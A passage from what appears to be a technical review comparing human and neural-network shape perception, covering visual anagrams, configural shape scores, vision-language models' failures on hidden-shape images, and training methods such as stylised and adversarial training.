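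The network's mistakes suggested that it was using local features of the outline rather than the overall shape. For a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight segments, its guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which all have straight edges but aren't shaped like a bear.

The researchers then chose six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. They cut each one up and rearranged the pieces. The network still had the right label in its top five for five of the six, and it gave "sweatshirt" for the scrambled shirt. Ten students who saw the scrambled figures for one second named 23% of them correctly, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. Next, the researchers restored the overall shapes but gave the outlines a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these figures correctly after one second. The correct label was never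 in VGG-19's top five, and its average rank was 96.

| Change to the silhouette | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The reversal is striking, but it rests on six pictures and a network from 2014. The comparison is also uneven in two ways. First, people could write anything, and all of them remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples. One described "some pieces of a broken guitar". VGG-19 has no label for a broken violin, so "violin" may have been the best answer it had. Second, the sawtooth edge adds a cue as well as removing one. The network often answered with poodles and other curly-haired dogs, so it may have treated the teeth as fur.

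In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues used simple shapes instead of animals and fur. They retrained AlexNet to tell outline circles from outline squares, and its error rate fell below 2%. They then tested it on eight new figures, which were either squares with sides made of small half-circles or circles made of small corners. AlexNet classified every square as a circle and the larger circles as squares. It classified only two figures by their overall shape, both of them circles with very small corners that may have blended into a smooth curve. Retraining the whole network gave the same answers as retraining only its last layer, and VGG-19 behaved the same way.

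They also changed the training images so that the small elements no longer predicted the answer. The network then gave many more answers that matched the overall shape. But further tests found no sensitivity to how the elements were arranged, so it must have found some other statistical difference between the figures. A network can therefore give more "global" answers by using a rule that ignores the arrangement. CNNs can learn to use configural cues, however, since Jang, Sinha and Boix have trained networks that do.

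In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder damaged images in a subtler way. They cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves. This preserves nearly every stretch of contour, but the two halves no longer fit together as an animal. Nanowerk's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) reports their conclusion that CNNs lack the configural shape perception people have. The method also has limits, because mirroring does not change a symmetrical figure and a black silhouette hides much of what people might use to notice a mismatch.

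Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, described the same contrast mathematically. An outline can be written as a sum of waves around it, with the slow waves giving the broad form and the fast ones the small bumps. People are much more sensitive to the slow waves than ImageNet-trained networks are.

Crowding provides further evidence. People find it hard to judge whether two short lines are slightly out of alignment when there is a vertical line on either side. The task gets easier if those flanking lines become the sides of a complete square, even though the display is more cluttered. The square evidently groups the flanking lines into one object, separate from the target. A network that only pooled nearby edges would not be expected to improve. Baker and colleagues report that Doerig, Bornet and others found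 that CNNs which process an image in a single pass can't explain the human result.

### Two animals from the same 16 squares

All of these images look damaged or artificial, and most of the networks are old. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) changes the arrangement of parts while still showing a recognizable object. The two pictures in each pair use the same 16 square pieces, which form, say, a wolf in one layout and an elephant in the other.

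They used an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text description. At each step, the generator estimated the noise twice, first treating the current image as a painting of a wolf, then rearranging its 16 squares and treating the result as a painting of an elephant. The program moved the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, combined the two estimates and removed that noise from the image. After many steps, the same squares formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the pictures are in black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface don't reveal which animal is shown.

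The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals. A network scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both images correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which a network classifies both images correctly. Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/81, or 1.2%. If a network classified 60% of the single images correctly and its errors were independent, it would get both right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs.

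Errors on the two pictures in a pair may not be independent, though, and this affects the score. A network that used only the set of pieces would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could get half of all the images right and still score zero. If a network gets 60% of single images right, its score can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how its errors are distributed across pairs.

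Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Two kinds of ViT did best: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and SigLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. The table's last column gives the single-image accuracy that would produce each score if errors were independent.

| Network | Pairs correct (of 72) | Configural shape score | Implied single-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
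| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1 | 1.4% | 12% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 4 | 5.5% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 17 | 23.6% | 49% |
| DINOv2-B | 44 | 61.1% | 78% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 56 | 77.8% | 88% |

People took the same test. They saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and chose from nine icons. The best networks scored nearly as well as people, whereas the CNNs in older studies seemed hardly sensitive to arrangement.

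The two ViT-B/16s in the table have similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% for the one trained on labels and 75.0% for SigLIP, so this standard benchmark doesn't reveal the difference between them. ResNet-50 and the label-trained ViT differ by only five pairs, which could easily be due to chance. The larger differences are reliable, because scores on a new set of 1,440 pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores.

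Rearranging the squares creates new local patterns where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the animal from these patterns alone. The BagNets are included to check this. A BagNet's patches can straddle the edges, so it should do well if the patterns there are enough, but it does hardly better than guessing.

That rules out cues up to 33 pixels wide, but a network could still rely on larger cues that cover only part of the animal. For example, four neighbouring squares, each 64 pixels wide, might form an elephant's head, and a network that recognised the head and ignored the legs could pass. The score therefore shows that a network relates neighbouring pieces to each other, but not that it uses the form of the whole body. The test is also easier to pass because, as in the cue-conflict tests, the scoring considers only the nine animals as possible answers.

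### How the high-scoring networks do it

In a ViT, patches exchange information only through attention, so blocking part of the attention shows which exchanges matter. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B, which divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away. In the other, it could attend only to patches further off. They applied the restriction to one layer at a time and left the class token alone. (The class token is the list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches for the final answer.)

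The score fell sharply when patches could attend only to their neighbours, especially when this limit applied to the middle layers, but it barely changed when patches could not attend to their neighbours. The ViT-B/16 trained with labels depended less on distant patches. A further test on all four sizes of DINOv2 blocked distant attention in every layer before or after a chosen point, and again found that the other layers couldn't compensate for its loss in the middle layers.

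The two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. If a diagonal move counts as two steps, a patch in the middle of the grid has only 13 patches within two steps, including itself. The first condition therefore removes 243 of the 256 patches and the second removes 13, so it's not surprising that the first does more damage. The "distant" patches also begin only three steps away, or 42 pixels, which is less than the width of one puzzle square. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood, but not how much of it comes from the far side of the animal.

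How a network represents position also matters. A standard ViT gives each patch a position code but must learn from examples how any two positions relate. Rotary position encoding instead rotates each patch's numbers through angles that depend on its position, so the attention between two patches depends directly on the offset between them, such as "three to the left and one up". Four versions of ViT-B/16 with rotary encoding scored between 48.6% and 52.8%, more than twice the standard version's 23.6%. Another kind of relative encoding gave 38.9%. These ViTs also learned from labels, so a network can score fairly high without captions or label-free training. Some of the gain may not come from the encoding itself if the versions' training differed in other ways.

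Doshi and colleagues believe that the training objective matters most. In DINOv2's training, one copy of the network receives a small crop of a picture and has to match the output of another copy that receives a larger view. Random crops push ordinary classifiers towards texture, but matching the larger view rewards DINOv2 for inferring the whole from a part. Captions may have a similar effect, since they often mention several things in different places. Training without labels is not enough, because masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing pixels, did not develop the same reliance on configuration. This account is plausible, but it comes from comparing trained networks that also differ in size and training data.

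### Local first, global later

The anagrams also show how the balance between pieces and arrangement shifts from layer to layer. Doshi and colleagues compared the activity produced by anagram pairs (same pieces, different animals), by pictures of the same animal made from different pieces, and by pictures that shared neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another large ViT trained with captions, pictures with the same pieces produced similar activity. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal began to produce similar activity too. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar the activity was.

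ResNet-50 never made this transition. Anagram pairs remained the most similar through to the output, and showing the same animal made pairs only slightly more similar, at the very end. Across all the networks, those with higher configural shape scores tended to show a stronger effect of the animal in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and a weaker effect of the pieces (−0.70).

So the networks that handle arrangement best go from parts to whole, the reverse of Navon's order. A network can therefore arrive at a human-like answer without anything like global precedence. This order doesn't by itself make the networks unlike people, because cells at the start of the human visual pathway also respond to small regions, and Navon's claim was about what people perceive first, not which cells fire first.

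*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, examined what the middle layers preserve. In high-scoring networks, information about where each patch lies stays geometrically accurate into the deeper layers, while information about what each patch contains changes to reflect its surroundings. A network needs both kinds of information to represent a trunk as attached to the front of a head.

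### Why plain ViTs pass one test and do badly on the other

Plain ViTs trained on ImageNet labels had a global advantage index close to that of humans, yet the label-trained ViT-B/16 got only 17 of the 72 anagram pairs right. The two studies may have used different trained copies of the model, and training can change the results a great deal. The tests also require different things of a network.

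The index requires only that changing the large shape has a big effect on the network's activity. Rearranging the elements of a compound figure changes the content at many positions, and a ViT attaches a code to every position. Its activity should therefore change a lot, even if nothing in the network connects the new layout with a category. The anagrams require that connection, because a network has to assign one layout to "wolf" and another layout of the same pieces to "elephant".

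On this reading, the labelled ViT detects arrangement but hardly uses it when classifying animals. That would fit its training, since local cues are nearly enough to solve ImageNet. It would also explain why a VGG-16 with random weights can have a positive index although it can't recognise anything. A simple check would be to run both tests on the same trained copies.

### A higher shape bias is not a higher configural score

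Several training methods make networks choose shape over texture on cue-conflict images. If these methods worked by teaching networks how parts fit together, the configural shape score should rise too. Doshi and colleagues tested three of them: training on images redrawn in the style of paintings, training on images with adversarial changes, and allowing only the most active units in each layer to pass on their signals. All three raised the shape bias considerably, but the configural shape score rose little or not at all.

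An earlier measure, from *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), gave a similar result. It takes how similar a network's internal activity stays when an image is moved, rotated or resized, and subtracts how similar it stays when pieces of the image are shuffled. The highest possible score is 1. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the two measures.

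| Training method | Change in shape bias | Change in configural index |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised images (ResNet-50) | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial changes (ResNet-50) | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Only the most active units | +0.468 | −0.05 |

The clearest case is the stylised ResNet-50, whose shape bias rose from 0.214 to 0.814 while its configural index rose only from 0.242 to 0.250. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most influenced a stylised ResNet-50, they often found small, detailed patches rather than the whole object. Such a network has become less responsive to texture without learning much about form. It might stop classifying a wrinkled cat as an elephant but still classify a heap of cat parts as a cat.

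### Does the score predict anything else?

A measure of arrangement would matter more for concept misgeneralization if it predicted how networks behave on other unusual images. Doshi and colleagues compared both the configural shape score and shape bias with four other tests across the 86 networks. For shape bias, they used a stricter version that also takes into account how many images the network classified by shape.

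| Test | Correlation with configural shape score | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy images | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Use of the object instead of the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Dependence on how spatial waves line up (phase) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of spatial detail used | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The configural shape score was the better predictor every time. The difference was greatest for the background test, where a network has to classify the foreground object and not the scene behind it. This makes sense, since relying on the scene is another way to classify an image without using the object's form.

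Training data and scale could account for much of this. DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are at the top of the ranking, and they learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. More varied images could make a network better at handling noise and also, separately, better at anagrams. Suppose that some measure of data and scale, z, had the same correlation r with the configural score and with noise robustness. The correlation that remained between the two after allowing for z would be

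$$\frac{0.81 - r^2}{1 - r^2}$$

This is 0.63 if r = 0.7, so most of the relationship would remain, but it is zero if r = 0.9. The paper doesn't make this adjustment, and its significance tests treat the 86 networks as independent, although eight are versions of DINOv2 and ten are ResNet-50s that differ only in the strength of their adversarial training.

Matching networks on ImageNet accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels and SigLIP have nearly the same accuracy, but SigLIP learned from captions and many more images. A better comparison would keep the data and training fixed and change only the position encoding. If the versions with rotary encoding also performed better on images with noise or misleading backgrounds, we would have good reason to think that using the arrangement of parts was helping.

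## Global and local cues in vision-language and image-generating models

SigLIP, the network that named both animals in 78% of the anagram pairs, learned from captions instead of class labels. Many vision-language models process images with a similar caption-trained network. By some measures these models handle global structure well, as SigLIP's result would suggest, but models from 2024 and 2025 also missed large shapes that people find easily.

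### From pixels to words

A vision-language model usually has three parts. The encoder, typically a ViT, turns the image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the user's question to produce an answer. Developers often use a pretrained encoder such as CLIP and leave its weights unchanged, so the language model can use only the image information that the encoder passes on.

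CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. Its training pushed the vector for each image towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. It can classify an image by comparing the image's vector with those for texts such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

CLIP only has to tell the right caption for an image from the others it is compared with. Training on a caption such as "a cat asleep under a chair" might encourage it to use global structure, because the caption mentions several things and how they are arranged. But if no other caption mentions both a cat and a chair, detecting some fur and a chair leg is enough.

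Training on captions seems to increase shape bias in some networks but not others. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured a shape bias of about 60% for a CLIP model with a large ViT as its image encoder. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 scored 21%, slightly less than an ordinary ResNet-50. Further training on ImageNet labels seems to undo much of the benefit, since a version of the large ViT with this training scored 32%.

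### How far a prompt can move the shape bias

Gavrikov and colleagues showed cue-conflict images to vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024. In one task, the model chose among 16 lettered categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, and a separate program matched the description to the closest category.

| Model | Shape bias, multiple choice | Answers matching either cue, multiple choice | Shape bias, description |
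|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 73.8% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 53.6% |

These figures are all well below the human 96% but far above those of the older CNNs. The improvement also reflects more shape answers, not just fewer texture answers. InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the shape for 61% of the images (the product of the first two columns), compared with 15% for a ResNet-50.

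Most of this shape bias seems to come from the encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of 11 models with its encoder alone. Adding the language model changed the shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points, and only four of the changes were statistically significant.

They then tried to change the bias by rewording the question. Asking for "the primary shape" made little difference, while asking for "the primary texture" had more effect. To find better wordings, they had another language model write a prompt, gave it the resulting shape bias and had it write another. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the neutral question gave a shape bias of 68%, and the search found prompts that lowered it to as little as 49% or raised it to as much as 72%. The true range may be narrower, because the search used the same images as the final scores.

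Altering the image had a much larger effect. Adding noise raised the same model's shape bias to 92%, and shuffling patches lowered it to 6%, though both changes reduced accuracy. People's shape bias, too, fell only to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

### Using an image generator as a classifier

Unlike a discriminative classifier, a model that generates images has to capture what objects look like. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers to test whether this makes a difference.

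A generator produces pictures, not labels, but it can indicate how well a picture fits a text. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the most probable class for an image x is the class y that gives the highest p(x|y). Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Jaini and colleagues added noise to the test image and had the model reconstruct it from the text "A bad photo of a cat", then did the same for every other class. They chose the class whose reconstructions were closest to the original:

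$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde{x}(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the image with random noise ε at level t, x̃ is the reconstruction, and w<sub>t</sub> is the weight given to noise level t. Suppose the test image is a dog with the texture of a clock. If the average error is 0.20 with the text for "dog" and 0.26 with the text for "clock", the predicted class is "dog". The third generator, Parti, builds images piece by piece and gives p(x|y) directly.

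The researchers also measured accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images, such as silhouettes, blurred photographs and rotated photographs, and compared the models' errors with people's. Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different images, so they used error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. If a model and a person each get 70% of images right, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them by chance. If they agreed on 71%, κ would be 0.31.

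| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts combined | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (very large classifier) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

The generators were the first models to reach the human range of shape bias, 92% to 99% across individuals. But their errors were less humanlike than their shape bias. Parti's errors resembled people's less than CLIP's did, and even Imagen, the best model on this measure, agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. All three generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also had difficulty drawing an upside-down dog.

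Training on noisy images may explain part of the shape bias, because noise hides fine texture. A ResNet-50's shape bias reached 78% when Jaini and colleagues added similar noise during both training and testing, although its accuracy on unusual images fell to 43%. But Parti doesn't learn by removing noise, so there must be other causes. The prompt may be one, since CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with the single "bad photo" prompt, which the generators also used, than with 80 prompts combined. Image size may also contribute, since Imagen worked with pictures only 64 pixels wide, but it can't be the main cause in general, because Stable Diffusion scored 93% at 512 pixels.

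*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a later study, bears more directly on concept misgeneralization. It compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets with a distribution shift. The generative classifiers did better on all five, measured either by accuracy on the shifted images or by accuracy on the group of images the classifier got wrong most often. On some datasets they were more accurate both with and without the shift. On others they were more accurate under the shift than discriminative classifiers with the same accuracy on unshifted images, as one would expect if they relied less on shortcuts. However, the diffusion method takes a lot of computation because it needs at least one reconstruction for every possible class.

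### Shapes made of scenery

The outline in a cue-conflict image encloses a single texture. A harder test builds the outline from objects unrelated to it, such as a village whose roofs and shadows together form a cat. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) made a dataset of more than 32,000 such images, called IllusionBench. They used an image generator with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the picture follow a given black-and-white shape. The shapes were everyday objects, company logos and emoji-like icons, and each appeared in 11 kinds of scene.

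The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4o and Gemini Flash. Most named the hidden shape in only 10–30% of images. Guessing among the icon set's six categories would score 17%. Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene. The scoring allowed a model to mention both, so naming the scene didn't rule out credit for the shape, as naming the texture can in a cue-conflict test. Sixty people got about 96–97% right, but they had seen instructions and worked examples first, so Hemmat and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

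In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used a similar method to create HC-Bench, which has 56 images with hidden words and 56 with hidden objects. They tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. When they asked what was in each image and whether it contained anything hidden, no model scored above 5.36% on either half. They then shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked again.

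| Model | Words, original | Objects, original | Words, shrunk | Objects, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 5.4% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.8% | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 91.1% | 98.2% |

Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 64 pixels wide replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with its average colour. Windows, leaves and faces disappear, but the broad pattern of light and dark that forms the word remains. People get the same effect by stepping back or squinting. Li and colleagues made some of the content hard enough that people need to do this, so the original scores don't show how models compare with a person who takes one normal look.

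Shrinking the images doesn't help every model. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, repeated the test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024. It scored 17.0% on the original images and 2.7% when they were 64 pixels long, perhaps because too little detail was left. Its score rose to 98.2% when the researchers showed it seven versions of each image, including blurred and high-contrast ones, and counted the image as correct if the model named the content in any of them, though seven attempts also make the test easier.

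### Where the shape gets lost

A model might miss a hidden shape because the question isn't about it, because the encoder loses it, or because the language model doesn't use what the encoder provides.

The wording of the question can't explain much. Li and colleagues even asked whether a particular word or object was in the image, which revealed the answer, and the best score on either half was only 10.7%. Telling models to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help either. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which reuses tasks from IllusionBench, tells models in its prompt that parts of the background form an icon, so a model that fails has at least been told what to look for. In IllusionBench, showing models up to eight solved examples didn't consistently improve their performance.

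There is better evidence against the encoder. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports an experiment that trained CLIP to recognise 16 kinds of object in five types of scene and tested it on six new types. When the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the best accuracy was 22%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Retraining the encoder as well raised accuracy to 73%. The standard encoder therefore keeps little shape information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, although the same architecture can learn to keep more. However, this classifier used CLIP's single summary of the image, while many vision-language models receive a vector for every patch and may get more information that way.

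The improvement from shrinking the images fits this account but doesn't prove it. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 0% to over 90% with the same weights, so its language model could name the content once the fine detail was gone. Li and colleagues suggest that a large image produces many nearly identical vectors for its textures, which obscure the hidden pattern. If so, the pattern might still be present across hundreds of vectors, and the model would fail partly because its language model doesn't combine them.

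Language models can discard visual information. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the probability that LLaVA-NeXT 7B assigned to each lettered answer for the cue-conflict images. The model put almost all the probability on one option, and shape and texture were the top two options for only 18% of images. Yet the encoder's output apparently contained both cues, since the whole model and the encoder alone often chose differently. The multiple-choice question called for a single answer, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when someone asks directly for a hidden shape.

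### Combining distant parts

In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) tested a related ability, connecting information from separate places in an image. In one task, the model had to decide whether an object made of several shapes reappeared in a second picture, possibly moved, rotated or resized as a whole. In another, each shape in a grid carried a label naming the next shape to visit, and the model had to report the colour of the last one. In the third, the model had to follow a wire through a circuit diagram. They tested the models in April and May 2025 and took a human baseline from a single evaluator.

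| Task | Guessing | Person | Models in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the same object | 50% | 100% | None significantly better than guessing |
| Follow the labels | 9% | 100% | Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly better than guessing |
| Trace a wire, five colours | 14% | 99.5% | Nearly all better than guessing |
| Trace a wire, one colour | 14% | not tested | Best score 27%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro |

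The three models that Berman and Deng checked, including o4-mini, read a single label correctly in 20 out of 20 images, so an inability to read labels doesn't explain the failures on the label task. In the wire task, a local cue can stand in for a relation between distant parts. When the wires differ in colour, a model can match the colour at the port with the colour at a component without tracing the wire. When all the wires are the same colour, this shortcut is unavailable and scores fall.

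The strongest models may still have been tracing the wires, though badly. In the one-colour version, each extra crossing multiplied Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of a correct answer by about 0.59 (a log-odds change of −0.53). Crossings would make the task harder for anyone following the line, but also for a model that guessed from the wire's general direction, and Berman and Deng consider the question open.

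Models also seem to do better when they can put what they see into words. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models struggled most to match abstract shapes that don't resemble any familiar class. But familiarity can also cause errors. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe models that answer a classic visual illusion correctly, then give the same answer after someone alters the picture to make that answer wrong. A good score on a well-known image may therefore come from memory.

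*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) reports the most recent of these tests, which used models current in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking were asked to copy 15 grids of 225 cells each. Each grid appeared once as an image of text, with "#" for a filled cell and "." for an empty one, and once as an image of black and white squares. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of cells reported as filled that were filled with the share of filled cells that the model found.

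| Model | Text symbols | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% |

With squares, the models classified 66–73% of the cells correctly, but about 73% of the cells were empty, so a blank grid would have scored as well as the best model. The gap between the two formats suggests that the models located characters much more precisely than plain shapes. However, the experiment was small, with one main run per condition, and it used public web interfaces that may have compressed the images. Levental also barred the models from using code or image-processing tools, which could have cropped or shrunk the pictures. Developers have released stronger models since February 2026, and none of the scores in this section apply to them.

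## Training networks to rely on shape, and the effect on robustness

If networks rely on local cues because those cues work well on their training images, changing the training might reduce that reliance. Several methods greatly increase shape bias, and many of the resulting networks also perform better on unusual images. But the training also changes other things, so the improvement may not come from using shape.

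### Giving every photograph the surface of a painting

The best-known method comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. Two photographs of lemurs can end up in different styles, so surface texture no longer predicts the label, but the animals' outlines mostly survive.

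They used a faster kind of style transfer than the one behind the cue-conflict images. It takes a filter's responses x to the photograph and gives them the mean μ and spread σ of that filter's responses y to the painting:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

A second network then turns the adjusted responses back into a picture. The responses keep their pattern across the image, so the layout stays roughly the same.

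The researchers trained BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, on the new images to check that local cues were no longer useful. The table shows the share of test images for which the correct label was among the top five predictions.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
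| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are much less useful in stylised images, but an accuracy of 48.9% is still far above chance with 1,000 classes. The images evidently keep some local shapes, such as eyes and wheels. That would explain why Doshi and colleagues found that this training hardly improved the use of configural shape.

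A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The researchers also tried training on stylised images and ordinary photographs together, and then finishing with photographs alone. They tested all the versions on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Corruption error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

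| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The network trained only on stylised images had the strongest shape bias, but it lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary images, and its corruption error was no better than the standard network's. It did better than the standard network on noise but worse on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes.

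The network in the last row had the best ordinary accuracy and the best object detection score, and the paper treats such gains as advantages of a shape-based representation. But Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured its shape bias at about 20%, no higher than a standard ResNet-50's. So the network kept some of the benefit of training on stylised images after it had lost its preference for shape.

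### Rewarding both cues

Making texture useless throws away a cue that is often right. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, kept both cues. They combined the shape of one training photograph with the texture of another and gave the result a mixed label:

$$y = \gamma\,y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\,y_{\text{texture}}$$

With γ = 0.8, an image of a cat with elephant skin is labeled 80% cat and 20% elephant, so the network has to detect both the shape and the texture to keep its loss low. The label depends only on shape when γ is 1 and only on texture when γ is 0. Gavrikov and Keuper tested all three versions.

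| Label for the mixed images | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Texture only | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 24.3% |
| Shape only | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 27.9% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 28.4% |

Rewarding both cues gave the best accuracy in every column, although the shape-only version had a slightly higher shape bias. The gap between these two versions is small enough to be chance. The gap between the texture-only and shape-only versions is more interesting, because their mixed images are made the same way but labeled differently. Training on the mixed images did almost nothing for robustness when the label followed the texture.

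### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training builds the worst-case changes behind adversarial examples into the training itself. Before each adjustment of the weights θ, an attack looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss, and the network then learns from the altered image with its true label:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

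The limit ε sets how much the attack may change an image. The next table shows Gavrikov and Keuper's results for networks where ε capped the change to each pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. "Renditions" are depictions such as cartoons, paintings and toys. The attack in the last column could change each pixel by at most half a level on this scale.

| Limit in training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Renditions | Attacked images |
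|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 73.7% | 40.1% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| 4 | 62% | 63.9% | 33.7% | 38.9% | 61.2% |
| 8 | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |

More shape bias does not always mean more robustness. Shape bias rises with each row of the table, but accuracy on renditions and attacked images peaks at a limit of 1 and then falls, while accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images falls throughout.

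This shape bias is also partly an artefact of the score, since adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS.

### Sparser, blurrier and younger networks

Doshi and colleagues found that letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals increases a network's shape bias but not its use of configural shape. Because this method changes the network rather than the images, it could help separate shape bias from the effects of more varied training images.

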